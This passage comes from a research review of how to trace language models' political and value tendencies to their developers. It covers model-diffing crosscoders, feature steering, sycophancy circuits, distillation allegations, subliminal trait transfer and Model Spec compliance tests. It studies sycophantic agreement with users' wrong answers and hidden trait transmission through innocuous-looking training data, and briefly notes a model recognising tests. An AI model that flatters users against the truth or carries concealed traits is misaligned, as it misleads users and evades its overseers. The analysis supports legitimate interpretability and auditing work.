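Jiralerspong and Bricken's solution is the *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder*, which divides the dictionary in advance. In their main version, 5% of the 131,072 features belong to one model, 5% to the other, and 90% are shared. A feature reserved for one model has a direction of length zero in the other, and only its own model's reconstruction error affects its training, so training does not push it to become shared.

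The researchers first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. The design found more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also usually raised more false alarms, by reserving features for concepts that both models had or for no real concept. They accept this because missing a dangerous behaviour is worse than investigating a harmless one. False alarms matter more for attribution, because each one could lead to crediting a developer with a trait that other developers' models share.

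Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each comparison they used 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chat conversations. Very few of the reserved features in the first comparison turned out to matter:

| Features in the Llama–Qwen comparison | Qwen | Llama |
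|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active, with a description that predicts where they are active | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude Opus 4.1 as potentially concerning | 251 | 351 |
| Political features with clear effects when steered | 4 | 1 |

The researchers fixed the number of reserved features in advance, so it does not measure how different the models are. Two nearly identical models would get the same number. Comparing two models from the same developer would show how many apparently exclusive features to expect from the method alone.

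Many of the flagged features are probably false alarms. Both reserved sets contained features for hacking, violence, sexual content and medical misinformation, even though the two models refuse such requests in similar ways.

### What the exclusivity score measures

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked whether a feature belonged to only one model by training a separate linear map to translate that model's activations into the other's. They steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, using open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The *exclusivity score* is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the effects had nothing in common.

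All the political features scored 5, but so did some features unrelated to a developer's outlook. A random sample of Llama features with perfect scores included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and the Qwen sample included ones for leap years and a web programming framework. A feature for floating islands made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the translated version made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". Qwen can surely write about islands, so the translation probably failed. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model.

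### What steering confirmed

The steering results are more convincing. The clearest ones come from a Qwen feature for alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Without steering, Qwen refused to explain the significance of 4 June 1989, but it gave an overview of the period when the researchers reduced the feature. When they increased the feature on a question about Tiananmen Square, Qwen produced something close to propaganda. Across 30 prompts on subjects such as Xinjiang and Taiwan, Claude's ratings of the text's alignment with the Chinese government rose and fell with the feature, and the text stayed coherent. Steering had almost no effect on Llama. The team also found narrower Qwen features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and criticism of Chinese lending as a "debt trap".

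In Llama, increasing a feature for American exceptionalism turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, but reducing it had no notable effect. This is much weaker evidence of a house view than the result for the CCP feature, where reducing the feature removed a refusal that users actually encounter. The American exceptionalism result shows what Llama can produce under steering, not what it tends to say. The tests also used extreme steering strengths of up to 10, when a strength of 1 adds a feature at the highest level seen in the training text.

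The second comparison found a similar CCP feature in DeepSeek's model and a feature for copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B. Reducing the copyright feature made the model try to write out song lyrics and film scenes, though it mostly invented them. Increasing it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

Of these findings, the copyright feature best supports the case for examining a model's internals, because the researchers had not expected it. Rager and colleagues' work on censorship had already led them to suspect a CCP feature. But expectations also shaped the search. There were more than 9,000 feature descriptions, too many for anyone to read, so the team had Claude flag features related to a list of concerns such as discrimination, censorship and deception. A search like this might well have missed a distinctive view of wealth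 taxes.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also trained the new crosscoder five times on the Llama–Qwen pair, with different random seeds and different numbers of reserved features. They found the CCP feature in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. The matches are loose, since in one run the CCP feature covered communist and other authoritarian governments in general. Because the two models were the same every time, the repetition shows only that the tool is fairly reliable.

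### Which developer put the feature there

In these experiments, "exclusive" means absent from the one other model in the comparison. The team compared Llama only with Qwen, so American exceptionalism could be just as present in models from Mistral or OpenAI. The other model may also still have the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Llama has no matching direction for CCP alignment, but they don't claim that Llama lacks information about the party's positions.

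DeepSeek built its model on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base, so finding the CCP feature in both companies' models doesn't show that Chinese developers train it in independently. Alibaba's pretraining may have produced the feature and both companies' post-training kept it, or each company's post-training may have added it separately. The base may also have had a weak feature that both companies strengthened. Anthropic acknowledges that the method doesn't determine where a feature came from or whether anyone intended it.

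The most useful missing measurement is the effect of steering the same direction in the Qwen3-8B base model. If steering changes how the base model continues a passage about Tiananmen, the feature was probably there before either company's post-training. If the base model has no such feature, both companies must have added it. Behavioural tests of the two finished assistants could then show whether one company's post-training strengthened the censorship.

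In preliminary tests, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder worked poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a variant for models that differ by narrow fine-tuning. The variant identified the purpose of the fine-tuning about as well as a method in which an AI agent repeatedly questions the model. A company's full post-training is much broader than the fine-tuning it was tested on, so the variant may not work as well on DeepSeek's model.

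Showing that a feature is a developer signature would take many more models. With four models from each of two developers, a permutation test could give a p-value as low as 0.03. That design needs 28 comparisons. Each comparison in Jiralerspong and Bricken's study took about 96 hours of processing on a high-end graphics chip, so all 28 would take roughly 2,700 hours. A well-funded group could afford this for models with downloadable weights, but only the developer can do it for closed models. Anthropic has used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests during training.

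### Political neutrality in Llama

Comparing a base model with the assistant fine-tuned from it avoids the translation problem because the two share an architecture. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) add that fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, so its effects should be easier to understand.

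*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and assistant versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Tam first used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the assistant's activations that separates the parties. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one, the Republican tweet scores higher on this direction about 93.5% of the time. Tam then gave both models 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would", and scored their activations on the same direction.

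The base model's scores covered a range of 1.75 and the assistant's a range of 0.40. The base model often took a side. It called Medicare for All a disaster, for example, while the assistant described the proposal neutrally. Tam also trained a sparse autoencoder on the tweets and identified five features with recognisable political content, including attacks on Joe Biden and progressive advocacy. These were occasionally active in the base model, but in the assistant all five were at zero on every prompt. Steering with the Biden feature made the base model dismissive of federal diversity programmes and steering with the advocacy feature made it supportive, but the assistant's description stayed balanced both times.

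Tam concludes that Meta's post-training left the partisan structure in place but reduced its influence on what the model writes. If so, a neutral answer doesn't show that post-training has removed a model's lean. Similarly, rounding R1 1776's weights brought the censorship back.

The evidence that the assistant still represents partisanship is good, since the direction separates the parties accurately in its activations. In earlier work, Tam also found that pushing the assistant along this direction could reverse its stance. The evidence about what post-training changed is weaker:

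- **The zeros may hide weak activity.** Tam's autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. A policy feature that fell from 60th to 70th place would look completely inactive.
- **The base was a low starting point.** The Biden feature was active on one prompt. Another feature was active on six, including prompts about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.
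- **The direction comes from the assistant.** As Tam notes, the base's scores on it can't be read as partisan positions without a separate direction trained on the base.
- **Style changed too.** The assistant used 244 different features across the prompts, compared with 706 for the base. Its largest contributor to the partisan score on 83 of the 84 prompts was a feature for formal, list-like writing, which was more common in the Republican tweets.

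Tam also reports that steering shifted the partisan score equally in both models, and takes this as a sign that the assistant's representations still respond. But the equality is guaranteed, because adding $\alpha d$ to the activations changes their score on a direction $\omega$ by $\alpha\, d \cdot \omega$ in any model.

The study covers only one model, so we can't tell whether this kind of neutrality is specific to Meta. Post-training also made Google's and Alibaba's models more neutral in *Whose Side Are You On?*, so an effect shared across developers is more likely. Tam cautions that the mechanism may not extend to other architectures or training methods.

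### Agreement with a user's stated opinion

Post-training can also strengthen something the base model already does. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied science questions that a model answers correctly by itself but gets wrong when the user states a wrong answer. They looked for the *attention heads* responsible, which are components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads.

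The team ran each question with and without the user's opinion. They then replaced one head's output in the run with the opinion by its output from the run without it, and measured how much of the model's original preference returned:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the model's preference for the correct answer over the user's answer. Suppose $\Delta$ is 4 without the user's opinion and −2 with it, and replacing one head's output raises it to −1.4. That head's effect is the 0.6 increase divided by the original drop of 6, or 0.1.

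In Meta's assistant, one group of attention heads in the earlier layers carries the user's opinion, and another group in the later layers retrieves the answer. On questions where the assistant had always given in to the user, replacing the output of the four strongest early heads reduced the rate from 100% to 13.5%.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the base model:

| | Early heads, which carry the opinion | Late heads, which retrieve the answer |
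|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the top ten, base | 0.051 | 0.12 |
| Average effect of the top ten, assistant | 0.116 | 0.12 |
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between the models' effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope (assistant's effects against the base's) | 1.33 | 1.01 |

The mechanism therefore existed before post-training, which more than doubled the average effect of these early heads and hardly changed the late ones.

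The team chose the ten early heads because they were strongest in the assistant. This exaggerates the rise, since some heads will rank highly partly by chance. But dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the spread of effects in the two models, which doesn't depend on that choice. The ratio is about 2 for early heads (1.33/0.68) and about 1.05 for late heads, so a rough doubling for the early heads looks plausible.

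Each effect is a share of the shift in the model's preference, so the doubling means that more of the shift passes through these heads, not that the model is sycophantic twice as often. The prompt format may also contribute to the difference. Chen and colleagues used the same wording for both models, but the wrong answer appeared in a user's message for the assistant and as another line of text for the base model.

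The team found similar groups of heads in Mistral's and Google's assistants, so the mechanism isn't specific to Meta. A developer's own contribution would be how much its post-training strengthens the early heads, but the team compared a base model with its assistant only for Llama. Hermes-3 would be a good next test, because in Huang and Cai's example disagreement affected it much more than it affected Meta's assistant. The two models also share a base, so researchers can match their heads one to one. The test should include both users who propose a different answer and users who only ask "Are you sure?" In Meta's assistant, only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same for both, so two developers could have strengthened different kinds of sycophancy.

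## Tendencies copied from other models or added when a model is served

A model's tendencies are easy to attribute to the wrong source. Some developers train on the outputs of their rivals' models, so a tendency in a model's weights may have come from another company. The system prompt, filters and routing also affect the answers users see in an app, so a tendency that appears there may not be in the weights.

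### Recognising a model from its text

Models write in recognisable ways, which helps researchers look for copying. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each assistant and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The classifier identified the right assistant 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

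The team then altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% |
| The words in random order | 88.9% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |

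The signal is partly in the choice of words, since it remains when the word order is lost, and partly in the content, since it also remains after translation. But "content" here includes how much detail a response gives and which points it covers, so it needn't involve an opinion. Two assistants that always oppose a wealth tax would be easy to tell apart if one often began with "Certainly" and the other with "Based on the text".

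To find out how well opinions alone identify a model, a researcher could have a judge reduce each answer to its stance. If two models, A and B, are equally likely to have written an answer, the best possible accuracy from its stance is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_s |p_A(s) - p_B(s)|$$

where $p_A(s)$ is the share of A's answers with stance $s$. Suppose A supports a policy in 50% of its answers, is neutral in 30% and opposes it in 20%, while B's shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. The best possible accuracy is 55%. From the full text, Sun and colleagues' classifiers separated every pair of the five assistants with at least 97% accuracy, which shows how little such a figure reveals about differences in views.

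The 97.1% figure isn't evidence of a developer signature either, because the test included only one model from each developer. The team's classifier for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 picked the right size 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For four assistants from different developers, accuracy was 96.3%. Models from one developer are therefore harder to tell apart, but far from identical. A proper test of a developer's style would be to train a classifier on some of each developer's models and check whether it assigns unseen models to the right developer.

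### Copying style through training data

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a model's style comes from its training data. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B bases on UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. The accuracy of a classifier that distinguishes the two models fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. (The match with the Qwen figure is a coincidence.)

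They then fine-tuned two copies of the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, one on responses from Meta's Llama assistant and the other on responses from Google's Gemma assistant. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, whereas two different bases had become hard to distinguish after training on the same text.

The experiment didn't measure opinions, but *Value Drifts* found that a model can pick up neutrality on immigration in the same way, from an OpenAI model's answers. If a developer trains on answers from a rival's model, the two developers' assistants are likely to resemble each other.

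A copied tendency can still be a house view, because the developer chose to train on a rival model's text. But copying changes the explanation, since the developer may have wanted the rival model's coding ability and picked up its manner on contested questions by accident. Copying also makes the tendency a weaker signature of the developer, because the two companies' models now share it.

### What developers say about their rivals

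Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a widely used and legitimate method, and says developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The same post accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and others in a memo to a US House committee the same month, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026).

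In September 2026, Anthropic made a much larger claim, attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used a fixed instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning, then used the results as supervised fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Two days earlier, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), US agencies including the FBI had named six Chinese companies that they said had since 2024 systematically mined American models, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

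These are Anthropic's allegations about its competitors. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much of the text was used to train a finished model, and most of the reported targets were skills such as coding and reasoning. Still, a researcher who finds that a recent Qwen model shares an unusual judgement with Claude shouldn't assume that Alibaba and Anthropic arrived at it independently.

A model's wording and its politics can come from different companies. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries. If that is true and DeepSeek trained on the results, some of its model's evasive answers could sound like Claude while following DeepSeek's policy. A classifier based on style would trace those answers to Anthropic, even though Claude itself might answer the same questions directly.

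### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model trained only on a rival model's coding answers might still pick up the rival's opinions through *subliminal learning*, in which one model acquires another's trait from seemingly unrelated data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues (2025). The researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student often starts naming the owl as its favourite animal.

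Cloud and colleagues claimed that this requires the teacher and student to share a base model. A simplified version of the theory shows why a shared base should help. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and a small change $\Delta$ to those weights gives the teacher its trait. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs first moves the student's weights by approximately

$$\eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

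where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $J$ records how the outputs on the training prompts respond to each weight. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta^\top (\eta\, J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

so the step never points away from the teacher's change, even if the prompts contain only numbers. This doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the trait. If the student has a different base, $\Delta$ has no particular meaning for its weights, and even this weak guarantee disappears.

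In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the claim on the small open Pythia models. They compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers, and counted the runs in which a student's preference was stronger than any control's.

| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
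|---|---|---|
| Everything (same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Tendencies can therefore transfer without a shared base, but the typical gain was tiny, even among the runs that worked. Some of the strongest transfers between different models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

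Transfer was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from its text, and sharing a base model with the teacher then gave no consistent advantage. However, those probabilities also cover animal names, and removing the names from training left almost no transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. This method matters most when the teacher's weights can be downloaded, since a company copying a closed assistant usually gets only its text.

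Other experiments in which the teacher and student had different bases found little or no transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in each direction between OLMo and Qwen. The largest rise was from 11.9% to 13.2%, for dogs, and four of the six preferences fell. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters passed some of the skill to a student through its answers to unrelated instructions, raising the student's accuracy from about 27% to 60% in the best case. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

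The training method also matters, so a negative result from one method doesn't rule out transfer with another. Feng and colleagues trained a student model on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after LoRA at its most restricted setting. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, but Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can also produce it with far more data. Companies have a lot of data, so using full fine-tuning may not prevent the effect.

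Opinions seem harder to transmit this way than favourite animals. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the ordinary method failed to pass on the view that AI is superior to humans, and that even simple preferences passed clearly in only one of four models. Hidden signals in numbers or code are therefore an unlikely explanation for a political view shared by models that two developers built on different bases. Visible slants in ordinary answers are a more likely explanation, and they are hard to filter out. Feng and colleagues describe a related experiment in which a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, could cross between model families through ordinary answers after filters had removed all references to the country. Later investigations found subtle traces of the preference in the text.

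Subliminal learning is more likely when two companies start from the same open base model, as DeepSeek and Alibaba did with Qwen3-8B. If one company trains on outputs from the other's assistant, comparing their models no longer separates the effects of each company's training.

### Similar mistakes without copying

Assistants from different developers resemble each other even when nobody has alleged copying. The 2025 paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were wrong on the same question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match 33% of the time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 models picked the same wrong answer. Random choices among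 the nine wrong options would put about 23% of the models on the most popular one.

Sharing a developer explains only a small part of this agreement, adding 2.2 percentage points in the regression for the 71 models. Raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation from the average added 13.5 points (5.5 + 5.4 + 2.6, where the last term is the interaction). In a larger set of 349 open models, sharing a developer added more (6.6 points) than accuracy did (5.0), but that set included many small and closely related models.

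More accurate models may agree on wrong answers because they learned the same misconceptions from the web, or because they picked the better of several wrong options. Some answers marked wrong may be right if the test's answer key has errors. Since two strong assistants will share many judgements anyway, researchers need to compare a suspicious resemblance with what is normal for models of similar ability. That baseline also depends on the prompt, since *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found that changing the prompt can reliably make answers more varied.

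### Testing a suspected copy

A *lineage test* tries to establish whether one model descends from another. If two models have the same architecture and downloadable weights, researchers can compare the weights, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. If a model was distilled from another but has a different base, its weights won't show the relationship, so researchers have to compare the models' behaviour.

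Sun and colleagues tried this with their five assistants and Microsoft's Phi-4, which was trained on a large amount of model-written text. They left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the other five, and used it to assign each of the omitted model's responses to one of those five. The classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's responses to ChatGPT.

That result isn't strong evidence that xAI trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The classifier also tended to attribute Claude's and Gemini's responses to ChatGPT, which may have had the most typical style of the group. It had to name one of the five, even when none was a good match.

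Researchers also need release dates to rule out impossible sources, because a resemblance between two models doesn't show which came first. The classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's responses to Phi-4, although the GPT-4o version in the test came out about seven months before Phi-4. It also attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek-V3's responses to Phi-4. Both models came out in December 2024, so a common source is more likely than one copying the other.

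The tendency must also be present in the suspected source, preferably in the exact version that the other company could have copied. Testing models from before and after the suspected copying gives stronger evidence. In this invented example, developer B may have trained its new model on answers from developer A's model, and developer C had no access to those answers. The scores measure support for a wealth tax, from 0 to 100.

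| Explanation | A, suspected source | B, old | B, new | C, old | C, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B copied A | 70 | 50 | 66 | 50 | 51 |
| The whole industry moved | 70 | 50 | 66 | 50 | 67 |
| B changed for its own reasons | 48 | 50 | 66 | 50 | 51 |

A single question can't show whether B copied A, because B had an even chance of moving towards A by luck. With many questions, a researcher can check whether B's score changed most where A and the old B differed most. But if the old B scored too low on a question by chance, both its distance from A and its later rise will look too large, which creates a correlation even without copying. To account for this, the researcher can repeat the calculation with other developers' models in place of A. If B copied A, it should have moved towards A more than towards any of them.

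If the base model is open, researchers can fine-tune it on the suspected source's answers and check whether the tendency appears. Copying is a less likely explanation if it doesn't, and a possible but unconfirmed one if it does.

### What the service adds

The system prompt can change an answer greatly without any change in the weights. In one subliminal learning experiment, Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, using one of three system prompts, and then tested it with each prompt. The table gives the share of answers about its favourite animal that mentioned a wolf, all at the same LoRA setting.

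| Prompt during training | Tested with "You are Qwen…" | Tested with no prompt | Tested with "You are ChatGPT…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| No prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Only the prompt at test time changes within each row. Testing the first row's model without its usual prompt would have missed most of the preference. In the second row, the name in the prompt alone raised the figure from 2.3% to 18.8%. This is a laboratory result about animals, but a company's assistant also runs with a prompt that typically includes its name.

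xAI's Grok is the best-known case of a prompt changing a deployed assistant's political statements. In May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts. In July 2025, after the account posted antisemitic remarks, xAI again blamed a change outside the underlying language model. Outsiders can't fully verify either explanation, but a study that tested Grok through X on those days could have mistaken a temporary instruction for the result of training.

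A tendency that comes only from a system prompt is the developer's choice, but it isn't a house view as defined here, because training didn't produce it. Businesses that use the same model with their own prompt may never see the tendency.

Routing, in which a different model may answer the request, is harder to notice. Some services send easy questions to a cheaper model from the same developer. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Infobae puts the number at about 300,000 requests in ten days. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek diverted requests from people who used its models through outside tools such as Claude Code. If so, a researcher who ran DeepSeek's model in Claude Code could have recorded Claude's behaviour under DeepSeek's name.

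Routing even some requests to another model distorts a score. If 40% of Kimi's answers and 70% of Claude's supported a policy, and the service sent a fifth of Kimi's requests to Claude, the measured figure for Kimi would be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%.

The classifiers that say little about opinions are useful here. For a model with downloadable weights, a researcher can run a local copy and train a classifier to distinguish its answers from Claude's. Let $h$ be the share of real Claude answers that the classifier labels as Claude's, $f$ the share of the local copy's answers that it wrongly labels as Claude's, and $o$ the share of the service's answers that it labels as Claude's. The routed share is then approximately

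$$r = \frac{o - f}{h - f}$$

With $h$ = 98%, $f$ = 3% and $o$ = 22%, the estimate is 20%. The value of $f$ has to come from the local copy, because a model trained on Claude's answers will sound like Claude even when nobody is forwarding requests. The local copy also has to be the same version as the hosted model.

### Separating the service from the weights

The simplest check is to ask the same questions through several routes, such as the consumer app and the API, the interface that software uses to reach a model. The API usually adds less to a conversation than the app does.

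| Comparison | What a difference may come from |
|---|---|
| Consumer app against API | The app's system prompt, stored information about the user, search tools, filters or routing |
| API with and without the app's published system prompt | The prompt |
| Local copy of open weights against a hosted version | The host's filters, a hidden prompt, rounded weights or a different version |
| The same model name on two dates | An unannounced update |

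If the API reproduces the tendency without a system prompt, the app's prompt can't be the whole explanation. But the tendency may still not be in the weights, because the developer can apply the same filters to the app and the API. Only testing a local copy rules that out, and closed models can't be run locally. For closed models, researchers can usually draw conclusions only about the model as served through a particular product on a particular date.

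Researchers therefore need to log the dated model version, the time, the host, the settings and the full system prompt, and to keep the raw answers. Since a model can change under the same version name, it also helps to include a fixed set of unrelated control questions in every session. If answers about cooking and arithmetic change on the same day as answers about immigration, the company has probably replaced the model or changed how it runs. If only the immigration answers change, a new filter or a new line in the system prompt is a more likely cause.

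## Telling intended policy from unplanned by-product

A researcher may trace a tendency to a developer's training and rule out copying, filters and prompts without knowing whether the developer intended it. A house view doesn't have to be intentional, since a developer can acquire one just by choosing a public dataset.

Knowing whether a company intended a tendency helps predict whether it will last, because the company will probably try to keep a tendency it wanted and remove one it didn't. Intent also matters for fairness, because "the company trained its model to take this side" is a claim about people's motives, which a difference in scores can't support by itself.

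### What bears on intent

The easiest evidence to get is a developer's published rules for its models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". But it also says that models don't fully match the rules, because training can lag behind rule changes, accidentally teach the wrong thing or miss unusual situations. A model can also learn the right answers for reasons that lead to wrong ones in other situations.

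*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test of how closely its models follow its Model Spec, using 596 prompts that cover 225 points in the document. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The highest score, 89%, went to GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader. Guo and Wolfe caution against reading much into the absolute scores, because the prompts don't reflect how often each situation arises in real use. Still, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed to comply on about one prompt in eight, so we can't assume that everything a model does is intended policy.

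Documents used in training are closer to the cause of a model's views. Claude helps rank responses for training its successors, so a principle in its constitution can directly influence their weights. OpenAI says the Model Spec is written mainly for people and describes the behaviour it wants rather than how it produces that behaviour.

An announcement is the most useful evidence of intended policy when it comes before the tendency appears. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) presented an update as strengthening users' freedom to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. If later models refused fewer contested requests, that would be evidence that OpenAI wanted the change. An explanation that appears only after people complain is weaker evidence.

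A correction after release shows that the company doesn't want the tendency now, but the company may have intended it at first and dropped it because of bad publicity.

### Where rules leave the choice open

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for questions that such rules fail to settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations. For each pair, a model wrote a request that forced a trade-off between the two values, plus two variants in which the user clearly favoured one of them. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each wrote about a third of the requests. After removing failed attempts, the team had more than 410,000 scenarios, about 300,000 of which it identified as sufficiently distinct.

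Twelve models answered each scenario: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a scale of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and a judge placed each response on that scale. The team measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the 12 scores, using whichever of the scenario's two values divided the models more. The models diverged substantially in over 70,000 scenarios.

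In one scenario, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price because of fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. The team also used Claude Opus 4 to identify the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others, and sorted these into 26 categories.

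| Value | Models that expressed it more often |
|---|---|
| Ethical responsibility; intellectual integrity | Claude models |
| Efficiency and resource optimisation; professional and technical excellence | OpenAI models |
| Emotional depth; critical thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 |
| Business effectiveness; personal growth and wellbeing; social equity and justice | No clear pattern by developer |

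The third row describes one model each from Google and xAI, so it can't establish a signature for either company. The first row may partly reflect the method, since the list of values came from Claude's conversations and a Claude model was the judge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

They also suggest that developers gave less thought to the values in the last row when training their models' character. That is possible, but there would also be no pattern if the companies had all deliberately aimed for the same balance. A clear pattern isn't proof of intent either, since Zhang and colleagues list pretraining data among its possible causes.

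### Disagreement and broken rules

Zhang and colleagues then checked the five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed public specification at the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document and judged whether a response complied. A response failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

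| Scenarios (1,000 of each kind) | At least one model fails | All five fail | All five fail, as a share of cases with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

In the headline result, violations, meaning scenarios where all five models failed, were 5 to 13 times as common where models disagreed most. The lower figure compares rates of 5.1% and 1.1%. The higher figure comes from grouping scenarios by how much OpenAI's models disagreed. All five failed in 9.7% of the most divisive scenarios and 0.7% of the least divisive.

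Zhang and colleagues argue that if five very different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault, because clear rules should allow at least one of them. However, the last column of the table barely changes, so most of the fivefold increase comes from a general rise in failures, which we would also expect if the divisive questions were harder. The best counterargument is that more varied answers should have made it rarer for all five to fail together, and this didn't happen.

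The individual cases are more convincing. Two responses from OpenAI models to a question about regional pricing took opposite sides, one stressing social equity and the other the market. Both broke the rule to "assume an objective point of view", though it's hard to say what an objective answer would have been. OpenAI trains both models under the same rules, so something else must have determined which side each response took. If all of OpenAI's models had favoured the market, the company would have had a house view on pricing that it had never written down.

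A rule can also be clear about what a model must avoid without specifying what else it should do. When a user in danger asked how to build self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but all of them passed the compliance check.

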